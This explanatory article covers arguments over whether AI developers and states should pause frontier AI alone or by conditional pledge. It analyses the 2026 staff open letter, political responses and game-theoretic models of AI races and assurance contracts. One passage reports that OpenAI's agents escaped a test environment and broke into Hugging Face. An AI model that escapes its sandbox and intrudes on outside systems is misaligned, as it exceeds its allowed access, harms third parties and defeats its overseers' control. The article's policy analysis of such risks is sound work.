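# Holdout states, unilateral pauses and conditional pledges to pause frontier AI

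## Why nobody wants to pause first

A unilateral pause is a halt to AI development by one company or state, whatever the others do. Few people recommend one, even among those who want AI development to stop. Most of them want their own company or country to stop only if its rivals do too. Since each rival can reason the same way, they may all prefer to stop together, yet none may stop first. Arms control negotiators have known this problem for decades. In AI, it became a mainstream political issue in the summer of 2026, when staff and chief executives of the leading American developers began publicly asking for a way to slow down together.

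### Frontier AI and who can halt it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the systems perform well on vast amounts of data and on practice tasks. Training and running them requires compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity.

A pause halts work that raises frontier capability, while safety research and the use of existing models may continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, the character who supports a pause explains that today's chatbots could keep running in America and China while the training of new ones slowed. Pacing is milder because it slows the growth of capability without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude,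 uses the word to mean making sure that companies take adequate time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to act as their developers intend), and that outside evaluators confirm it. A company that slows down alone still loses ground, though less quickly than one that stops, so the same worry applies to pacing and pausing.

The effect of a pause depends on very few decision-makers, because frontier training needs so much compute that only a handful of companies can do it, nearly all of them in the United States and China. The American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese ones include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. *America First*, by a commentator at mtslive, calls China the only country besides the United States with a serious AI sector. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in July 2026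 that an agreement need not start out global, because the United States and China would be enough to begin with (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi). If a country without a frontier developer declared a pause, the frontier would advance as before. But a single holdout, meaning a state or company that is capable of frontier development and stays outside an agreement, may be enough to make the agreement ineffective.

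### The argument in five steps

The case against pausing alone is short enough to set out in full.

1. A company or state pauses by itself and stops raising its own capability.
2. Its rival continues.
3. The rival catches up and takes the lead.
4. A world in which the rival leads is worse than one in which the pauser leads.
5. So the pause does harm.

People apply these steps to two different situations and often conflate them. Sometimes the rival is another company, quite possibly in the same country, and the fourth step depends on that company being less careful. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warns that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. At other times the rival is a state, usually China, and the fourth step depends on a judgement about governments. An American lab that stopped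 for half a year might fall behind another American lab with hardly any change in the relative positions of the United States and China.

A firm can hold back a public release while continuing its internal research, as the mtslive commentator points out, so the evidence for what a pause actually stops is the company's record. Individual companies do sometimes halt work briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. This shows that the first step is not purely hypothetical, though a brief stop after an accident is a much smaller step than holding off while competitors build the next generation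 of models.

Whether the rival continues depends on what it wants and what it believes about the other side. The evidence on this comes from game theory, laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation, the stated positions of Washington and Beijing, and the history of nuclear arms control. The pause supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue argues that China has the stronger incentive to accept a mutual halt because it is behind. Favaro and Clark write that the temptation to cheat on a halt is strong, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. Both claims can be true, since a country that is behind may sincerely prefer a mutual pause to a race and still prefer a secret lead to either.

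Catching up is the easiest step to measure. The capability lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which can differ from the catch-up time, the time the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader has stopped. The two would be equal if the follower moved at the leader's old speed and gained nothing from the leader's current work. But some of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that the leader has published or that others have copied or leaked. The mtslive commentator uses diffusion to challenge the whole argument. If Chinese developers advance largely by training on the outputs of American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and no treaty would be necessary. The commentator calls this speculation and adds that Chinese labs have pioneered techniques that American labs now use, so the dependence is partial at most.

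A shortage of chips should also slow a follower's last stretch to the frontier. The Decoder reports on an analysis, cited in an Anthropic policy paper, that puts the total compute capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at four per cent of that of the American market leader, Nvidia, in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to access to American compute through data centres abroad.

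The length of the pause also matters, though the simple argument leaves it out. If a follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level and the leader pauses for three, the leader is still ahead when it restarts, but by less. The follower would draw level during the pause only if it lasted longer than the catch-up time. "Never pause alone" is therefore a different conclusion from "never pause alone for long", and the longer the estimated catch-up time, the more they differ.

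Measurement can't settle whether a world led by the rival would be worse. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Someone who accepts this has a reason to fear a Chinese lead even if Chinese developers are just as careful as American ones. In a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker argues for a worldwide treaty on the grounds that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, threatens people everywhere if anyone develops it anywhere. If that is right, it matters much less who wins. Racing to stay ahead protects nobody, and neither does pausing alone, because a single holdout can still create the danger.

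The conclusion also follows only if the harm of losing a lead outweighs whatever the pauser or the world gains from the extra time, and the steps do not include that comparison. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he makes that case for a coordinated slowdown. How much of the benefit would remain if one company slowed down alone depends mostly on what the others did in the meantime.

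### Who used the argument in the summer of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The version that thezvi reprinted had 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By a count that thezvi quotes, signatories made up about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's, so the letter is better evidence about senior researchers than about the workforce. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop alone,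 so survival requires coordination. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. That comparison is open to dispute. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts saying that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that apply the same terms to every company at the same time.

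Politicians drew a different conclusion from the same premises. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that when Amodei published his essay in September, Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was asked about regulation on CNN and replied that "China will overlap us". Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge, but added that companies wishing to slow down should do so (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He thus applied the argument to the government but not to companies. If all the leading American companies slowed down, however, China would gain as much ground as under a legal moratorium. In the press, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI, wins, and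 called slowing down self-sabotage.

Campaigners for a pause mostly accept the argument as well. In the summer of 2026, the activist group PauseAI was asking for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that would ultimately rest on a binding international treaty. The *Theory of Change* on its website argues that the first company to develop a new AI can make a lot of money and the first country can gain a lot of power, so the group expects no single company or country to pause. The Astral Codex Ten dialogue complains that opponents of a pause overlook this position. Its opponent keeps refuting a unilateral halt that the supporter never proposed.

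Some critics distrust the companies' use of the argument. Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should set its own pace at all, an objection that does not refute the five steps.

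### Three ways out

A conditional pledge is a promise to pause if named others, or enough others, do the same. It addresses the second step, since nobody has to stop while a rival continues. In an assurance contract, the pledges bind nobody until a stated number or share of participants, called the participation threshold, has signed. David Krueger, an AI researcher and campaigner quoted by Astral Codex Ten, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, which is a forecast rather than a promise. They also wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Ball had raised the last point in March, in questions that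 appear in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), where he asks what happens if one party believes the conditions for ending the pause are satisfied and the other does not.

The word "conditional" has two meanings in AI policy. Here, a conditional pledge is one that depends on what other developers do. Companies have also promised to pause if a model reaches a certain capability, regardless of what their rivals do. Nolan gives the example of OpenAI, whose safety policies define a "critical" tier of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed that line, which OpenAI had not confirmed. If the condition in such a promise is met, the company has to stop even though its competitors carry on, which puts it in the position that the five steps warn against.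 One agreement can contain both conditions, as when two states promise each other to halt once either of them builds a model above an agreed danger level.

One side can also take a limited step first and invite the others to follow. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced large cuts in nuclear weapons this way, without a treaty. Amodei's plan begins similarly. Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and he called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The later steps depend on coordination within the industry and then between governments. The unilateral step is a form of inspection and gives up little of Anthropic's lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the pattern, pairing proposed principles for legislation with voluntary actions by Anthropic. PauseAI (2024) went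 further and argued that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause right away. The same proposal conceded that nobody can expect a country or company to keep pausing for long if the others do not join.

**Pressure on those who stay out.** The remaining approach targets the third step by trying to keep the holdout from catching up. Restricting compute is the obvious way to do this, because a few firms design and make nearly all the advanced chips. PauseAI names a "supply-chain pause" as its alternative to a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, already describes a pause in which participating governments would ban exports of these chips to those that refused to join. Governments applying such pressure may also have to place far-reaching restrictions on their own people. Ball asks whether the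 United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and data centres in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of its own AI researchers and semiconductor engineers.

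## Game theory: is pausing a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Axios called the race to build frontier AI a prisoner's dilemma. If it is one, a promise to pause is worth little without enforcement, because each side does better by breaking it whatever the other does. Several philosophers and economists think the race is, or could become, an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Neither side in an assurance game wants to break a pause that the other is keeping, so the difficulty is convincing each side that the other is keeping it.

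### Four payoffs and one belief

Suppose two states each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value one state places on each of the four possible outcomes.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | a (mutual pause) | c (pausing alone) |
| This state races | b (racing alone) | d (mutual race) |

In both games the state prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, and would rather race than pause alone. The games differ only in how a compares with b:

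- Prisoner's dilemma: b > a > d > c
- Assurance game: a > b ≥ d > c

In an assurance game the right choice depends on how likely the other state is to pause. Call that probability p. Pausing is worth a with probability p and c otherwise, while racing is worth b with probability p and d otherwise. Pausing is therefore better when

p × a + (1 − p) × c > p × b + (1 − p) × d,

which rearranges to

p > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

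Here d − c is what a state loses by pausing while its rival races, and a − b is what it gains by pausing instead of racing when its rival pauses. In a prisoner's dilemma a − b is negative, so a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pause.

If a state values a mutual pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2 and pausing alone at 0, it should pause only if it thinks the other state is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If its leaders came to fear catastrophe more, and the value of racing alone fell to 2 and of a mutual race to 1, the threshold would drop to one third. A state that thought its rival equally likely to pause or race would therefore race in the first case and pause in the second, although both are assurance games.

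That example leaves c, the value of pausing alone, at 0, but a rival's uncontrolled AI would also endanger the state that paused. If c also falls by 1, the threshold is one half instead of one third. Greater fear helps a pause most when leaders think their own racing would add to the danger even if the rival was already racing.

A conditional pledge protects the party making it from having to pause alone. This removes the main reason to race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each party is still tempted to cheat.

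Public statements rarely show which game the speakers think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same, because in that game too, everyone does better if all pause than if all race. An interviewer could learn which game they think they are in by asking whether they would keep to the pause if they could secretly break it.

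### Where the two readings come from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, teams competing to build a powerful AI choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and competition leads them to give up too much. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the model also implies that knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. The model assumes that a catastrophe does no more harm than winning does good, which favours racing.

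*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game. It starts from the beliefs of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, it argues, racing threatens even the winner. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be fatal to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to building superintelligence itself.

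Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a player who believes the chance that the other will also show restraint is above one ninth, which is why they think inspection could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

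Another of their examples is much less encouraging. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States races because the chance of the worst outcome is 10 per cent if it races and 20 per cent if it holds back. This is still an assurance game, since the United States would hold back if it knew that China would, but it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. The difference between one ninth and nine tenths comes entirely from the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose.

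### How much must leaders fear catastrophe?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to find when a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The model sets the value of a mutual pause at zero and assumes that a state racing alone either controls its AI and wins, or loses control and everyone is doomed. If doom is D times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom exceeds 1 / (1 + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

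How bad it would be to lose the race does not appear in this formula, because a state that races alone cannot lose. The post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the same fear means that a state must be surer its rival will pause before it is willing to pause itself. Suppose that the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. The state then needs to be 44 per cent sure if defeat is as bad as victory is good, and 71 per cent sure if defeat is five times as bad.

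Roussel and colleagues develop a fuller model, in which one state may be ahead. It has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard in compute, research and wealth. It is zero when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It is measured against a safe win, so C = 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
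- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's chance of winning.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The value of s is a judgement based on surveys, including one in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

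The appendix gives two thresholds for each state. Let r be the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike, and let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing. A state will pause in response to a rival's pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1,

and will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the equations give these values:

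| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Both a smaller prize and greater uncertainty therefore make pausing easier. (The paper's text refers to the wrong pair of charts for the effect of the prize, but the captions and equations agree.)

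Roussel and colleagues call the possible results "worlds". In the first row of the table, two level states are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, where both race and no other outcome is stable. When C is above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they are in Trust, which is the assurance game. By the formula from the payoff table, a state in Trust must be 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause in order to pause itself when C is 2, but only 31 per cent sure when C is 4.

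The fourth world, Subversion, exists only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses and the laggard races. If the settings are those in the first row, except that the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance from 10 to 33 per cent. The laggard will race unless C is above about 3.7. Even knowing this, the leader prefers to pause once C is above about 1.0, because it is still likely to win and its victory would be safe. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, a unilateral pause is therefore the leader's best policy, even though the laggard will take the risk of racing.

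That result depends on an unusual meaning of "pause", in which a state keeps developing AI slowly and with perfect safety, and may still build superintelligence first. A leader that stopped raising its capability altogether could not win, and the reason for pausing unilaterally would largely disappear. The model also uses the same value, 0.15, for both the risk that racing creates and the speed it gains. If racing saved a lot of time at little risk, the temptation to race would be much stronger.

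Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium are improving because fear of losing control has grown since 2023. They cite open letters, American polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the new government safety institutes. The declaration and the institutes show that governments have acted on the concern, not only researchers and the public. But signing a declaration or founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead, so these steps are weak evidence of how its leaders weigh catastrophe against victory, which C is supposed to measure.

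### Changing the payoffs one at a time

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in three steps. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They warn readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, not their exact values, but the numbers help show which argument the conclusion depends on.

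| Step | Mutual pause (a) | Racing alone (b) | Pausing alone (c) | Mutual race (d) | Belief needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None is enough |
| A lead is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Above one third |

The first revision is based on the dangers of a hurried race. Misaligned AI might take over, but even obedient AI could lead to misuse, preventive war, a chain of social breakdowns or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical safety research would not remove these other risks, and laws and institutions take time to adapt. A race would also make safety research less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

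Despite this, the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the danger only from the payoff when both sides race. They could reasonably have subtracted some of it from the payoff when only one side races too, since a single hurried developer can also lose control of its AI. They would then have reached an assurance game sooner.

The second revision lowers the value of racing while the rival pauses, on the grounds that a lead may not bring domination. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing is still as good as pausing if the rival pauses and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will pause would still race.

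Only the last revision produces an assurance game. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could bring joint safety research, less tension and agreed rules. This is the weakest step, since it assumes much of the cooperation whose feasibility is in question. If hostile states both halted with no joint research and little trust, mutual restraint might still be worth only 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Such threats would make racing alone less attractive, but they are unsure whether to recommend deterrence because it could escalate into war.

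They also point out that a state's choice affects its rival's. Racing may persuade the rival that it has to race too, while holding back makes the rival less likely to race. If so, each state partly controls p, and treating p as fixed understates the case for restraint. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

### When each side can watch and respond

A single choice between pausing and racing leaves out how each firm might react to the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster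 may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold.

Profits grow with a firm's own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh then summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same. They look for equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone, and find three ranges:

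- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits the firms get by both racing instead of both pacing. The upper limit is the extra growth one firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival is racing. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

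In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either equilibrium is possible. If the leader slows to the pace of safety and the rival does the same once it catches up, both are safe from then on. If the rival never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it waits for the rival and 0.3448 if it races at once. In that case, waiting lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make it race.

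The pacing strategy requires the leader to give up its lead. Whenever one firm is ahead, the follower races, and if the leader slows at all, it eventually lets the follower catch up. The strategy also has to begin early enough. Models already above the safety threshold continue to create risk during a pause, so if the frontier is far above the threshold, waiting for safety takes too long and both firms race.

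If the firms start level at the safety threshold and can see each other's progress immediately, there is no prisoner's dilemma in this model. Below the lower limit, both do better by racing than by pacing. Above it, both prefer to pace and can do so, because neither can gain much from cheating when the other would respond at once. For example, each could pace for as long as the other does and race forever after any violation.

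Secrecy can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden until they are deployed. A firm that races in secret can build up a lead before its rival finds out, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is then stable only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each would have a reason to cheat. This is a strategic argument for letting outside evaluators see a company's internal models, as Anthropic has offered to do.

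*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each suspect the other might never stop, whatever the danger. Any decision to stop is permanent. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even where each firm would stop if the other did. With moderate trust the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a rival's decision faster does not always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

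### What is a lead worth?

The more a lead is worth, the more a state gains by racing alone and the more it loses by pausing alone. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that China could use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons.

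Nuclear weapons are also the main obstacle to such an advantage, because a state that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways around them that worry some analysts. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers so that they could be destroyed, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But Rendall and colleagues say that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

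Whether the leader in an AI race could dominate its rivals depends largely on the size of its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead large enough for dominance would be hard to keep. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage or bomb data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by AI might open a large gap before anyone could react, but they argue that it would also make it more likely that nobody remained in control.

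Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts Amodei's view that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other used AI in more of its factories. Drones also need minerals, components, engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its time to act was running out, and provoke an attack on Taiwan or on American AI projects.

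These doubts are strongest against the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. They are weaker against a long lead, which a long unilateral pause might give a rival. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies even to a long lead. They think AI would need to improve extremely fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, and that developers are most likely to lose control when it improves fast. A leader who trusted the developers' safety methods could accept this argument and still want to race.

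### The case that it is still a prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma does not require a decisive lead. It is enough that leaders value being first more than they fear the extra risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, express this in a single condition. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost for the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever

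(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > shared cost.

If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the cautious country's chance of coming first falls to 20 per cent, the left side is 2.4. With a shared cost of 2, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. With a shared cost of 4, they are in an assurance game, and each should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will.

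In every version of this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because the shared risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This assumption is the main difference from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a cautious leader may avert a catastrophe by winning the race. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, since a second hurried project adds another chance of an accident. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

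Evidence about leaders' beliefs also partly supports the pessimistic reading. Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins, which suggests he places a very high value on being first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, opposed a unilateral moratorium, arguing that it would hand China "an enormous advantage". It cited the Alibaba chief executive's plans to invest more than 53 billion dollars on the way to superintelligence.

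It is harder to tell which game company leaders are in. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and 10 per cent is the point at which the game changes for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. A commenter on the post adds that leaders may have a personal reason to hurry, because superintelligence could keep them from dying of old age.

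Companies also make decisions one model at a time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* finds that if the next model promises large profits and seems to carry little risk, a firm will want to build it whatever its rivals do. The same firms might face a prisoner's dilemma today and an assurance game several models later. They might not recognise the change in time, particularly if each new model seemed only slightly more dangerous than the last. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate in this way to a series of games and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

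Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly can cooperate by threatening to retaliate later. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. If leaders expect AGI soon, a cheater may get the reward before retaliation does much harm.

The two governments may be playing different games. If one believes that it can control superintelligence and would gain from racing alone, it will race. The other may prefer a mutual pause, but it can see that its rival will not join one, so it races too. A mutual pause therefore requires that both governments prefer it to racing alone and that each has good reason to believe the other does.

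## Theory of conditional pledges and participation thresholds

A conditional pledge is one way to give rivals confidence in each other. Economists worked out the theory of such pledges for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they help pay for them. People are tempted to let others pay for these goods, much as a developer is tempted to let others pause.

### How an assurance contract works

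Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to keep out a flood. If enough others help to build it, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. If too few others help, a resident who helps loses 100 in wasted effort, and one who stays at home gets 0. Staying at home is better in both cases, so nobody builds the dike and the town floods.

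Residents may stay at home because they fear wasting their effort, or because they hope to benefit from other people's. A town where nobody would knowingly free-ride could still flood if each resident expected the others not to turn up.

The mayor can deal with the fear by announcing that work will begin only if enough people gather at the town hall to finish the dike. This is an assurance contract, and it reduces the possible loss from 100 to 0. Residents still have a reason to free-ride, since one who expects enough others to come gets 950 by staying away and 900 by going. The mayor can prevent this too by announcing that work will begin only if everyone comes, so that nobody can enjoy a dike that others built. Under such a rule, even purely selfish people have no reason to stay away if they expect everyone else to come, a result Tabarrok credits to work by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal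 in 1984 and by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman in 1989.

However, residents who expect someone to be missing have no reason to walk to the town hall. The walk takes a little trouble, so they stay at home and the plan fails. For an AI company, the equivalent of the walk might be a fall in its share price when it announces that it is willing to stop.

### What a binding pledge changes

Two states deciding whether to pause can use the same device. Suppose each can sign a pledge to pause that takes effect only if both sign, and otherwise both keep racing. The table shows what one state gets in an assurance game and in a prisoner's dilemma.

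| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign and both pause | 4 | 3 |
| Either refuses, so both race | 2 | 2 |
| Both sign, and this state cheats | 3 | 4 |
| Both sign, and the other state cheats | 0 | 0 |

If the pledge is binding, nobody can cheat and only the first two rows matter. A state that signs gets 2 if the other refuses, the same as if it had refused itself, and more if the other signs. Signing therefore never leaves a state worse off in either game. In the assurance game, a state that would have paused without the pledge only if it was more than two-thirds sure its rival would pause should now sign even if it thinks the rival has a one-in-a-hundred chance of signing.

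The games differ once both states have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by cheating, so a penalty has to cancel that gain. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be greater than 2. The collapse of the pause could also serve as the penalty. If a state that is caught gets only 2, because the other resumes racing at once, cheating lowers its expected payoff when the chance of getting caught is above one half.

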